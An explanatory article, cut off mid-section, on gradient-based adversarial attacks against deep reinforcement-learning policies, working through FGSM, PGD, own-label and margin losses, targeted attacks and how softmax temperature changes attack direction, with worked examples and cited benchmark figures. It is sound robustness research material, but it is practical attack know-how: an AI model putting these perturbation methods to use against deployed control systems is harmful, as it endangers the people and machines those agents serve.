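# Gradient-based adversarial attacks on deep reinforcement-learning policies: losses, norms, softmax temperature and when the attacks fail

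## What does a gradient attack on a policy do?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, collects numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the agent's actions. A very small, carefully chosen change to a neural network's input can cause a large change in its output, and a gradient-based adversarial attack exploits this weakness. The attacker differentiates the network to find which small change to the agent's observation will most disturb its next decision, then feeds the agent the altered observation.

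Researchers first found the weakness in image classifiers. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which exploits it with very little computation. Attacks on agents followed in 2017. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) credits Behzadan and Munir with an early demonstration, and *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) tested FGSM against three kinds of agent on four Atari games. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still lists changes to observations among the most heavily studied attacks in the field.

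### The agent and its policy

At each time step the agent receives an observation, picks an action and gets a reward. The observation might be the last few frames of a video game, or a dozen joint angles and velocities from a simulated robot. The policy is the function, here a neural network, that turns an observation into an action or into a distribution over actions. A deterministic policy always gives the same action for the same observation, while a stochastic one gives probabilities and the agent samples from them. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, such as one game. (Training usually gives later rewards a little less weight, through a discount factor γ just below 1.)

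Six kinds of agent turn up repeatedly in work on these attacks.

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the deep Q-network, or DQN. It outputs one Q-value per action, which is the return the network predicts for taking that action now and acting well afterwards. The trained agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, so its policy is deterministic. The Atari version takes four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, as input and chooses among 4 to 18 actions.

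A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) uses a network with two outputs, an actor and a critic. The actor is a softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The critic estimates the expected return from the current state. Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016) trained the network with many copies of the agent running in parallel in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

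TRPO and PPO also train stochastic policies, and both are mainly designed to keep each training update from going too far. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) limits how much the action distribution may shift in one update. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) uses a simpler method. It clips the ratio of new to old action probabilities, for example to between 0.8 and 1.2, so that pushing the ratio further doesn't improve the training objective. For robot control, the paper's network outputs the mean of a Gaussian distribution, from which the agent draws a continuous action such as a torque.

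DDPG handles continuous actions with a deterministic policy. A DQN cannot easily handle them, because finding the best of infinitely many actions would take a separate optimisation at every step. Discretising the actions doesn't help much, because even a coarse discretisation can produce too many of them. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) point out in *Continuous Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a seven-jointed arm with only three settings per joint has 2,187 actions. DDPG's actor instead outputs the action directly, and a critic estimates that action's Q-value given the observation.

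*Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) describes SAC, which pairs a critic with a stochastic actor and rewards the agent for randomness in its actions as well as for return. SAC's "temperature" sets how much that randomness counts during training and is unrelated to the temperature in an attacker's loss.

All six are open to the same kind of attack. Training software already computes how a network's output changes with its weights, and can just as easily compute how the output changes with the input.

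### What the attacker may touch

In an observation attack, the attacker adds a change δ to the true state s that the agent would normally observe. The policy chooses its action based on s + δ, but the environment still transitions from s. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a car that plans its route from a GPS reading. A false reading doesn't change where the car is, but it can send the car into a wall because the car steers as if it were somewhere else.

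At each step of an attacked episode, the environment is in a state s, and the attacker computes a perturbation δ with every coordinate within a budget ε. The policy receives s + δ and picks an action, but the environment applies that action to s and returns the reward for taking it in s. At the next step the attacker computes a new δ from the new true state, so the perturbations do not accumulate in the environment. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) conclude in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* that any loss must therefore come from the agent choosing a poor action. By contrast, an attack on the dynamics, such as changing the friction of the floor, can reduce the agent's reward without changing any of its decisions, because the same action leads to a different state.

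Even the best policy for a task can fail under attack. Zhang and colleagues construct an environment with three states in which the best policy takes action 2 in the first state and action 1 in the other two. The attacker shows the agent the second state when the agent is in the first, and the first state when it is in either of the others, which reduces the policy's total reward to zero. A policy that acts at random earns less than the best policy when there is no attack, but this attacker cannot hurt it because its actions don't depend on what it observes.

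A white-box attacker has the victim's network, including its weights, and can differentiate it directly. A black-box attacker lacks this access and commonly uses a transfer attack, which means training a substitute network on the same task, computing perturbations on it and applying them to the victim. Behzadan and Munir attacked DQNs this way, and *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that their perturbations transferred between different network architectures. Huang and colleagues tested one attacker that knew the victim's training algorithm and architecture but not its random starting weights, and another that did not know the algorithm either. The attacks grew weaker as the attacker knew less, but even the less informed attacker cut returns substantially in most of the games.

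Both attackers can also write to the network's input. Some of the perturbations that worked for Huang and colleagues were so small that they vanish when the image is stored at the usual 8 bits per pixel, so someone who could only tamper with a camera or a screen could not deliver them.

### From a linear function to FGSM

The method is easiest to see on a linear function. Let x be the observation as a list of n numbers, let w be a list of fixed weights, and let the score be

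w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

Adding δ turns the score into w·x + w·δ, and the attacker controls only the second term. That term is a sum of separate products wᵢδᵢ, so the attacker can settle each coordinate on its own. If no coordinate may change by more than ε, the most that coordinate i can add is ε|wᵢ|. The attacker gets it by moving xᵢ up by the full ε where the weight is positive and down by the full ε where it is negative. The best perturbation is therefore

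δ = ε sign(w),

and it raises the score by ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|). To lower the score by the same amount, the attacker reverses every sign.

Suppose an agent with three inputs pushes a cart right when its score is positive and left when it is negative. Its weights are (2, −1, 0.5) and its observation is (0.3, 0.4, 0.2), so the score is 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.3 and the agent pushes right. An attacker with ε = 0.1 wants the score below zero.

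| Input | Weight | True value | Change | Value the policy receives | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.20 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.4 | +0.1 | 0.5 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.05 |

The score falls by 0.35, to −0.05, and the agent pushes left. Random noise of the same size would probably not have changed the action, because only this one of the eight ways to move three inputs up or down by 0.1 does so. More generally, Goodfellow and colleagues note that noise averaging zero has, on average, no effect on a linear score, since its contributions tend to cancel.

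In this example, the agent keeps pushing right for any ε below about 0.086 (0.3 divided by 3.5). Because ε sign(w) is the best perturbation for a linear score, no other perturbation within that budget could change the action, so the failed attack proves that the policy is safe at this observation. The same inference does not hold for a deep network.

The shift also depends on the number of inputs, n. Goodfellow and colleagues note that if the weights have an average size m, the shift is εmn, which grows with n even though no single input changes by more than ε. With 28,224 inputs and weights as large as those above, an ε of roughly 0.00001 would be enough for the same shift of 0.35. This estimate makes the attack look easier than it usually is, since networks with many inputs usually have smaller weights. But even if the weights shrink in proportion to 1/√n, the shift grows as √n.

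A deep network is not linear, so FGSM pretends that it is, close to the observation. The attacker first picks a loss J, a number that rises as the policy's output gets worse. (For discrete actions it usually measures how far the policy has moved from the action it currently prefers.) For a small δ,

J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + ∇J(x)·δ,

where ∇J(x) is the gradient, the list of rates at which the loss changes with each input. This is the linear problem again with the gradient in place of w, and the answer has the same form:

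δ = ε sign(∇J(x)).

The whole attack costs one backward pass through the network.

For the cart agent, the standard loss for a two-way choice, log(1 + e^(−score)), has the gradient (−0.85, 0.43, −0.21), whose signs match the changes in the table. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that FGSM is exact for logistic regression, the type of model used here, because the loss is a monotonic function of a linear score. The sign function discards the size of the gradient, so a gradient a thousand times smaller would give the same perturbation, but a gradient of exactly zero would give none.

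Goodfellow and colleagues argue that the linear approximation works on deep networks because designers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. Huang and colleagues add that trained networks often behave linearly over surprisingly large regions. Where a network does not behave linearly, the gradient at the true observation can point the wrong way for a step of length ε.

### Many small steps

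Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with curvature by recomputing the gradient as it goes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

xᵏ⁺¹ = Π(xᵏ + α sign(∇J(xᵏ))),

where α is a step size smaller than ε and Π, the projection, returns the point to the allowed set. When the limit is ε per coordinate, projecting just means clipping each input to within ε of its true value. With ε = 0.1 and α = 0.04, an input that keeps moving the same way has shifted by 0.04 after one step and by 0.08 after two. The third step would take it to 0.12, and the projection cuts that back to 0.1.

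On the linear cart agent, PGD ends at the same point as FGSM because the signs of the gradient never change. PGD's extra steps help only when some component of the gradient changes sign along the way.

PGD can also start from a random point inside the allowed set. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, which is why people call PGD a "universal" first-order adversary. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) repeats this description for a DQN-type agent that regulates voltage. But the evidence came from classifiers of digits and small photographs, and Mądry and colleagues allow that there might be isolated points with a much higher loss that gradient steps seldom reach. A policy that withstands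 PGD has passed a harder test than one that withstands FGSM, but it has not been proved safe.

### Scoring the attack

Measuring the damage from an attack takes two numbers for a policy, but only the error rate for an image classifier, where the only damage is a wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues, for example, drove a simple classifier of handwritten digits to 99.9% error with ε = 0.25 on pixel values between 0 and 1.

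The share of actions changed is the fraction of steps at which the policy prefers a different action when given the perturbed observation instead of the true one. Both observations have to come from the same true state, because an attacked episode soon reaches situations that the unattacked one never did. For a stochastic policy, the evaluator should also compare the most probable actions or the probabilities themselves, since two random draws can differ even without an attack. For continuous actions, nearly any perturbation changes the output a little, so the evaluator has to measure the size of the change instead.

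The fall in return is measured by comparing whole episodes with and without the attacker. Huang and colleagues averaged the return over ten episodes for each setting and found that FGSM with ε = 0.001 often cut this average by half or more.

How often an attack changes the policy's action does not determine how far the return falls, because some wrong actions do not affect the return and others end the game. As Schott and colleagues observe, a perturbed observation affects the rest of the episode only if it changes the decision. FGSM and PGD do not directly minimize the return, since they raise a loss at one observation without accounting for what happens next. An attacker who wants the lowest possible return has to plan ahead. Venkatesh and colleagues point out that against a fixed policy this is a reinforcement-learning problem, in which the attacker's actions are perturbations and its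 reward is the negative of the victim's. They train a DQN to solve it.

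## How is the gradient obtained when the policy chooses among discrete actions?

FGSM increases a loss that compares the network's output with a target. An attacker of an image classifier can use the correct label as the target, such as "7" for a picture of a seven, but a policy's inputs, such as video game frames, are not labelled with the correct action. The reward cannot replace the label, because it comes from the environment after the agent has acted, and the attacker can usually differentiate only the network.

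### The policy's own choice as the label

Huang and colleagues take the policy's own preferred action as the label. The attacker runs the network on the true observation, notes which action gets the highest probability, and looks for a perturbation that makes this action less probable. The loss is the cross-entropy between the policy's output and a distribution that puts all its weight on the preferred action. If k is that action and pₖ is its probability, the cross-entropy reduces to

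J = −log pₖ.

This loss is 0 when the policy gives action k a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as pₖ approaches 0. Attackers of image classifiers had already used the same method when they did not have the true label.

The method relies on the policy being good at its task. If the preferred action is a mistake, pushing the agent away from it may raise the return. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) saw this in *RoAd-RL* with a PPO agent that was rather bad at landing a simulated spacecraft. Its best average reward in training was 122.5, against 273.4 for a DQN on the same task. Across budgets from 0 to 0.05, the PPO agent's return was about 28% higher under FGSM than without an attack, and about 43% higher under PGD. They warn against interpreting this as robustness because small perturbations can act as noise that happens to help a weak policy.

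The gradient of J shows what the attack is actually pushing on. The network first computes a logit zᵢ for each action i, and the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …).

Differentiating J with respect to the observation gives

∇J = the sum, over every action i other than k, of pᵢ(∇zᵢ − ∇zₖ).

Each bracket is the direction in which rival i gains on action k fastest. The attack follows a mixture of these directions, weighted by each rival's current probability, so a rival with probability 0.3 has thirty times the weight of one with probability 0.01.

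### Why a DQN needs a softmax

A3C and TRPO agents output action probabilities, so the loss above works for them unchanged. A DQN picks the action with the highest Q-value (argmax), which gives that action probability 1 and all the others 0.

Suppose the Q-values for three actions are 1.2, 0.2 and −0.2. The policy's output is (1, 0, 0), so pₖ = 1 and J = 0. A slightly different observation might give Q-values of 1.1, 0.3 and −0.2, but the output is still (1, 0, 0) and J is still 0. The loss is flat, so its gradient is zero and FGSM leaves the observation unchanged. The output changes only where two actions tie for first place, and it jumps there, so it has no gradient there either. An attacker who ran FGSM on this loss would record no damage, even if the policy were very easy to attack.

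The Q-values vary with the observation, but the argmax hides this. Huang and colleagues therefore replace the argmax with a softmax of the Q-values at a temperature of 1, which leaves the Q-values unscaled. The three Q-values above then give probabilities of 0.62, 0.23 and 0.15, and a loss of 0.48 that responds to small changes in the observation. Other temperatures change the weights of the other actions and can change the attack's direction.

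Only the attacker's calculation uses this softmax, and the DQN still takes the action with the highest Q-value. Softmax preserves the order of its inputs, so the DQN switches away from action k exactly when another action's probability exceeds pₖ. If an attack lowers pₖ from 0.62 to 0.45 and k is still the most probable action, the DQN still takes k, whereas an A3C agent, which samples its actions, would take k less often.

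Unlike an A3C output, 0.62 is not the probability that the agent takes the action. Training fits Q-values to returns, so doubling every reward in the game would change the number.

Later work kept the substitution. *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Fischer, Stalder and colleagues, 2019) formulates FGSM with a softmax and treats Q-values as one kind of logit. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021) uses the same softmax, with an adjustable temperature, to measure how much blanking out a single pixel disturbs a DQN's decision.

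### The attack step by step

At each time step, the attacker does the following.

1. Run the network on the true observation x and read off the logits, or the Q-values for a DQN.
2. Store the action k with the highest score as the label.
3. Apply the softmax to the scores and compute J = −log pₖ.
4. Hold the network's weights fixed and backpropagate J to the input, which gives ∇J(x).
5. Set δ = ε sign(∇J(x)).
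6. Clip x + δ to the range that the inputs can take, such as 0 to 1 for pixels.
7. Give the result to the policy, which picks an action by its usual rule.

PGD repeats steps 3 to 6 with a smaller step size, projecting back onto the allowed set each time. The label from step 2 must stay the same throughout. If the attacker picked a new label after the action changed, the next step would push the policy away from the new action and possibly back to the original one.

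For example, suppose a small robot can go forward, turn left or turn right. Its first input, x₁, measures how clear the path ahead is. Its second, x₂, measures how far to the left its goal lies, and is negative when the goal is on the right. The robot observes (0.3, 0.05), and the attacker has a budget of ε = 0.2. The network is simple enough to write out in full, and its logits are the same three scores as before.

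| Action | Formula for the logit | Logit at (0.3, 0.05) | Probability | Logit after the attack | Probability after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 4x₁ | 1.2 | 0.619 | 0.4 | 0.326 |
| Left | 4x₂ | 0.2 | 0.228 | 1.0 | 0.594 |
| Right | −4x₂ | −0.2 | 0.153 | −1.0 | 0.080 |

The policy's most probable action is "forward", so "forward" is the label. Lowering x₁ makes both other actions more likely relative to "forward", and the first component of the gradient is −4 × (0.228 + 0.153) = −1.52. Raising x₂ raises the logit for "left" but lowers the one for "right", so the two effects partly cancel, and the second component is 4 × (0.228 − 0.153) = 0.30. The signs are (−, +), so the perturbation is (−0.2, +0.2) and the policy receives (0.1, 0.25). "Left" now has the highest logit, and the robot turns left.

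The loss rises from 0.48 to 1.12, whereas the linear approximation behind FGSM predicts a loss of only 0.84. Every logit here is a linear function of the inputs, but the softmax and the logarithm add curvature, which in this case helps the attacker.

### Aiming at a chosen action

An untargeted attack moves the policy away from its preferred action and accepts whatever replaces it. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks an action t, uses it as the label, and goes down the loss instead of up:

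δ = −ε sign(∇(−log pₜ)).

Suppose the attacker wants the robot to turn right. The gradient of −log pₜ is (2.48, 4.30), so the perturbation is (−0.2, −0.2) and the policy receives (0.1, −0.15). The logits become 0.4 for "forward", −0.6 for "left" and 0.6 for "right", and the robot turns right.

Any ε above 0.125 is enough to stop the robot from going forward, but making it turn right takes an ε above 0.175. A targeted attack never needs a smaller ε than an untargeted one, because the target action has to score higher than every other action, while an untargeted attack succeeds as soon as any other action scores higher than the original choice.

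Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the targeted form against DQNs, including one that steers a vehicle around pedestrians. Their target is the action with the lowest Q-value at the true observation. They take one targeted FGSM step instead of searching within the budget for an observation at which the agent takes that action, because the search could require a lot of computation and such an observation may not exist. They also give each input its own limit, since a robot's observation can mix positions, angles and torques, and a change of 0.1 means something different for each.

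The action with the lowest Q-value may not do the most harm, since Q-values are only the network's predictions. Fischer and colleagues point out that a targeted attack can also guide an agent into particular states.

### The margin loss

The attacker can also skip the softmax and work on the scores directly. The margin loss is the best rival's logit minus the logit of the preferred action:

M = (highest zᵢ among the actions other than k) − zₖ.

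At the true observation, M is the negative of the action gap. The attacker raises M, and the policy's top action changes exactly when M passes zero. For the robot, M starts at 0.2 − 1.2 = −1.0 and its gradient is (−4, 4), so the step of 0.2 raises M to 0.6. The cross-entropy has no such threshold. With three actions, a loss of 0.8 means that pₖ is about 0.45. Action k is still the top action if the other two probabilities are 0.30 and 0.25, but not if they are 0.50 and 0.05.

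The two losses can also give perturbations in different directions. If the robot's goal is straight ahead, the robot observes (0.3, 0). "Left" and "right" then have equal probabilities, so their contributions to the cross-entropy gradient for x₂ cancel, and FGSM changes only x₁. The logit for "forward" falls to 0.4, the other two stay at 0, and the robot still goes forward. Also moving x₂ by 0.2 in either direction would raise one of the other logits to 0.8 and change the action. An attack with the margin loss finds this perturbation because the loss uses only one rival action, whichever of the two the program picks. PGD with the cross-entropy would find it too if it started from a random point, which breaks the tie.

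An attack that follows only one rival action may pick a poor target. The second-ranked action's score may be hard to raise by changing the input, while the third-ranked action's score responds strongly. An attacker with enough compute can run a targeted attack toward each rival in turn, which takes at most 17 runs on an Atari game.

The margin loss comes from work on image classifiers. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, compared seven losses for targeted attacks that seek the smallest perturbation producing a chosen label. A margin on the logits worked best. In their average case on handwritten digits, with one of their three methods for keeping pixels in range, it succeeded every time with a mean perturbation length of 3.47. Cross-entropy also succeeded every time, but with a mean length of 4.35. The same margin computed on the softmax probabilities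 succeeded only 44% of the time.

Part of this result may not carry over to FGSM, which fixes the perturbation size at ε and so doesn't have to balance it against the loss. Carlini and Wagner minimise the size of the perturbation plus a constant times the loss, and they attribute cross-entropy's poor performance to the lack of a single constant that balances the two terms throughout the search.

The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) calls their function "margin loss". In reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues apply the same idea to Q-values, but as a defence. They search for the perturbation that most raises the Q-value of the best other action relative to that of the DQN's original top action, and train the network to keep the original action's Q-value higher.

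### Early evidence from Pong

Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, arrived at the own-label cross-entropy independently of Huang's group and at about the same time. They trained an A3C agent on 42 by 42 pixel frames of Pong until it played optimally, then compared FGSM with random noise. Noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.02 had little effect on the agent, but raising the upper limit to 0.05 or higher severely damaged its play. FGSM succeeded at much lower levels, in tests with ε = 0.001 and ε = 0.005, which are fifty and ten times smaller than 0.05.

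The comparison is a little uneven because noise between 0 and 0.05 can only brighten pixels. It raises the frame's brightness by 0.025 on average, and some of its effect may come from that change.

Their other experiments asked how often the attacker has to act, all with ε = 0.001:

- Perturbing only every tenth frame, and leaving the rest alone, was not very effective.
- Computing a new perturbation every tenth frame and adding the old one to the nine frames in between worked as well as attacking every frame afresh.
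- Perturbing only when the agent's critic estimated a value above 1.4 was very effective, although it touched only a fraction of the frames.

The second result means that a perturbation computed for one frame still works on the next few, at least in Pong, where consecutive frames look similar. The attacker can then skip nine of every ten gradient computations.

The third attack perturbs frames when the critic's estimate is high. That happens when the agent is close to scoring, so a wrong move is then most likely to lose it a point. The attack did far more damage than the blind attack on every tenth frame, although both used a similar number of perturbations per episode (about 120 and 125). It needs access to a critic, which A3C supplies.

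Kos and Song also mapped which actions the agent chose as they shifted a single frame in the direction of the FGSM perturbation and in a random perpendicular direction. The map was fragmented, with small patches of different actions close together. But Pong's six actions have only three distinct effects (up, down and stay), so an own-label attack can count as successful when it only swaps an action for its duplicate, which doesn't affect the game. The map was still fragmented after they merged the duplicates, so duplicates don't fully account for the agent's vulnerability.

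These results come from one game and one training algorithm, in a short workshop paper that presents most of its results as curves. The paper showed that the attack works and that timing matters, but it provides little evidence of how large these effects are in other games or with other training algorithms.

### What later evaluations use

Evaluators now treat a single own-label FGSM step as a baseline. Sun, Zheng and colleagues call it MinBest in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) because it minimises the probability of the best action. They compare it with other attacks on Atari agents. Their random noise moves every pixel up or down by the full ε, so it matches FGSM in size and does not systematically brighten the frame. The table gives mean returns for some of their DQN agents over 1,000 episodes.

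| Game | ε | No attack | Random noise | One FGSM step (MinBest) | Ten steps with momentum | Learned adversary (PA-AD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | 21 | −10 | −14 | −21 |
| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 95 | 53 | 52 | 19 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 34 | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 44,725 | 17,012 | 15,823 | 0 |

These results support the early finding about noise more strongly. Noise of the same size did almost nothing in these four games, while one gradient step reduced the agents' return by between 45% and 65% in three of them and turned a perfect score in Pong into a clear loss. Taking ten steps instead of one did little further damage. The learned adversary did much more damage in most of the games. A stronger optimiser cannot explain the difference, because the learned adversary also takes only one FGSM step per frame. Against a DQN, a second network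 trained by reinforcement learning picks a target action, and the FGSM step is meant to raise that action above its best rival. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* likewise lists PA-AD and a related method, SA-RL, as the advance on the perturbation attacks of 2017.

Evaluators now usually use PGD when they want a stronger test without training an adversary. Zhang and colleagues ran ten untargeted steps with ε = 1/255 against ordinary DQNs. The return fell from 21 to −21, the lowest possible score, in Pong and from 34 to 0 in Freeway.

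The 2026 benchmark by Mohan and colleagues still runs FGSM on DQN, PPO and SAC agents, alongside ten-step PGD and JSMA, which changes only the few most influential inputs. Averaged over the same range of budgets, the DQN's return on the spacecraft-landing task was 79% of normal under FGSM, 85% under PGD and 92% under JSMA.

Surprisingly, PGD did less damage than FGSM here. Mohan and colleagues suggest that a single step is already enough to move the observation across the boundaries between actions. Their step size may also contribute. Each of PGD's ten steps moves an input by ε/10, so without a random start an input reaches its limit only if all ten steps move it in the same direction, whereas FGSM moves every input with a nonzero gradient by the full ε at once.

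## How does the softmax temperature change the direction of the attack?

An attacker who applies a softmax to a DQN's Q-values has to choose a temperature T, which divides the Q-values before the softmax. Huang and colleagues chose 1. A different temperature can direct the attack toward a different action and determine whether it succeeds, even though the policy stays the same.

"Temperature" has other meanings in reinforcement learning, but only the attack temperature leaves the agent unchanged. Changing the training temperature produces a different network. In SAC, for example, training with temperature τ pushes the policy toward probabilities proportional to exp(Q/τ), as *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) explains.

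The sampling temperature changes how a trained network picks its actions. *Reannealing of Decaying Exploration Based On Heuristic Measure in Deep Q-Network* (2020) describes agents that explore by sampling from a softmax of their Q-values, which is nearly uniform at high temperatures. The temperature affects the return even without an attack. In Atari tests, *Stochastic Policies Deterministic Minds* found that always taking the top action was best in three games, while some randomness was better in five, by more than 57% in Breakout. An evaluator who changed the temperature between the clean and the attacked episodes would therefore confuse its effect on the return with the effect of the attack.

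Sampling temperature may have little effect on the attack. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026) used altered images to steer the choices of agents that operate a computer, and varied the sampling temperature from 0 to 1. The success rate barely changed, except that it fell slightly for one agent.

### The gradient at temperature T

With the logits divided by T, the probability of action i is

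pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + …).

The attacker's loss for the preferred action k is then

J = −log pₖ = −zₖ/T + log(exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + …).

The first term has the gradient −∇zₖ/T. The gradient of the second is (1/T) times the sum of pᵢ∇zᵢ over all actions. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the two combine into

∇J = (1/T) × the sum, over every action i other than k, of pᵢgᵢ, where gᵢ = ∇zᵢ − ∇zₖ.

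The temperature T changes the gradient's direction only through the probabilities. It also scales the gradient by 1/T, but that affects only its length, which FGSM discards when it takes the sign. The vectors gᵢ, which point in the direction where each rival action gains fastest, don't depend on T.

If the policy has only two actions, as with the cart agent that pushes left or right, there is a single rival and the gradient is (p/T)g, where p is the rival's probability. The gradient has the same direction as g at every temperature, so in exact arithmetic T makes no difference to FGSM. On a real computer, a low T can make the gradient round to zero, and then the attack does nothing.

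With three or more actions, T decides how the rivals share the weight. For two rivals i and j,

pᵢ/pⱼ = exp((zᵢ − zⱼ)/T).

Suppose the runner-up's logit is 1 higher than the third action's. The runner-up then has 2.7 times the weight of the third action at T = 1, about 22,000 times at T = 0.1, and only 1.1 times at T = 10.

As T falls toward zero, the runner-up takes all the weight and the attack follows g for that action alone, as it would with the margin loss. As T grows, the weights become equal, and the attack lowers the preferred action's logit relative to the average of all the logits. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022) prove both limits for image classifiers in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* and call the loss at the high-temperature end "relative cross-entropy".

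If two competing actions have exactly equal logits, the softmax gives them equal probabilities at every temperature. This happens with "left" and "right" when the small robot's goal is straight ahead, and the attack from that observation fails at every temperature.

A very low T is risky when some actions are duplicates. In Pong, the runner-up will often be a duplicate of the preferred action, because the two lead to the same return. An attack that pushes the policy only toward the runner-up may then use its whole perturbation budget to swap one duplicate for the other.

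### When a low temperature works and when it fails

Take a policy with two inputs and three actions, and an attacker who may move each input by up to ε = 0.6. Assume that the logits are linear in the inputs over this range. At observation A, the preferred action's logit is 1 above the runner-up's and 2 above the third action's, with

g₂ = (1, 1) and g₃ = (−2, 1).

Raising the second input favors both the runner-up and the third action, but raising the first input favors one and lowering it favors the other. The first component of the gradient is proportional to p₂ − 2p₃, so it is positive when the runner-up has more than twice the weight of the third action. This happens when exp(1/T) > 2, or T < 1/ln 2 ≈ 1.44.

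Below this temperature, the perturbation is (0.6, 0.6). The runner-up gains 1.2, which is more than the gap of 1, so the action changes. Above that temperature, the perturbation is (−0.6, 0.6). The runner-up gains nothing and the third action gains 1.8, which is less than its gap of 2, so the attack fails.

At observation B the gaps are 1 and 1.2, with

g₂ = (0.5, 0.5) and g₃ = (−2, 1).

The runner-up still has the smallest gap to the top action, but its logit responds only weakly to the inputs. The best perturbation closes only 0.6 of its gap of 1. The third action can gain 1.8, which is more than its gap of 1.2. The attack moves towards the third action when 2p₃ exceeds 0.5p₂, which means exp(0.2/T) < 4, or T > 0.2/ln 4 ≈ 0.14. At lower temperatures it moves towards the runner-up and fails.

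| Attack temperature | A: third action's share of the rivals' weight | A: perturbation | A: action changes | B: third action's share of the rivals' weight | B: perturbation | B: action changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | under 0.01% | (0.6, 0.6) | yes | 12% | (0.6, 0.6) | no |
| 0.5 | 12% | (0.6, 0.6) | yes | 40% | (−0.6, 0.6) | yes |
| 1 | 27% | (0.6, 0.6) | yes | 45% | (−0.6, 0.6) | yes |
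| 2 | 38% | (−0.6, 0.6) | no | 48% | (−0.6, 0.6) | yes |
| 5 | 45% | (−0.6, 0.6) | no | 49% | (−0.6, 0.6) | yes |

The weights change gradually with T, but the sign step makes the perturbation change abruptly. A small change in T can therefore turn a successful attack into a failed one, while a large change may have no effect.

Any temperature between 0.14 and 1.44 works at both A and B, but a moderate temperature can fail at other observations. Suppose that at observation C the gaps are 1 and 5, with g₂ = (0.5, 0.5) and g₃ = (−6, 3). The runner-up is again out of reach, and the third action can gain 5.4. But the third action starts so far behind that it gets enough weight only when T is above 4/ln 12 ≈ 1.61, so no single temperature works at both A and C.

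These attacks still fail when PGD starts from the true observation. At A with T = 2, the first small step goes toward the third action. This brings the third action closer and increases its weight, so later steps continue in the same direction and end at (−0.6, 0.6), still 0.2 short. With small steps and a random start, PGD reaches the successful perturbation at A from about 39% of the starting points in the allowed square.

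### Trying each rival in turn

The attacker can avoid choosing T by targeting each rival action separately. To favor rival action i over action k, the attacker raises zᵢ − zₖ. The gradient of this difference is gᵢ at any temperature, so the perturbation is ε sign(gᵢ).

This finds a successful attack at all three observations, targeting the runner-up at A and the third action at B and C. If the logits are linear and the step for every rival fails, no perturbation within the budget can change the action. For a deep network, one may still exist, but the failure is not due to a poor mixture of rivals.

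In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) measured how much the mixture can weaken an attack on image classifiers. They attacked networks trained to resist attack, using a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Without an attack, one network correctly classified 72.58% of the images in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Untargeted cross-entropy reduced this to 44.06% in 213 seconds, and separate runs targeting several classes reduced it to 38.81% in 1,241 seconds. So the cross-entropy attack missed a perturbation within the budget for about 5% of the images.

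They also recovered nearly all of the difference without the extra runs. Their best method first pushes away from the tenth-ranked class until the choice of that class settles, then switches to the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss. It left 38.94% in 215 seconds.

The DLR loss divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, so multiplying every logit by the same number doesn't change the loss. It can still give a bad direction. A single sign step on this loss changes the action at A but not at B.

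A policy usually has far fewer actions than CIFAR-100 has classes. With three actions, trying every rival action takes two backward passes, which is little enough compute to do routinely.

### Why "temperature 1" differs from game to game

If a game's designer multiplies every reward by a positive number c, every true Q-value changes by the same factor. The best action doesn't change, but the attacker's softmax does, because

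exp(cQ/T) = exp(Q/(T/c)).

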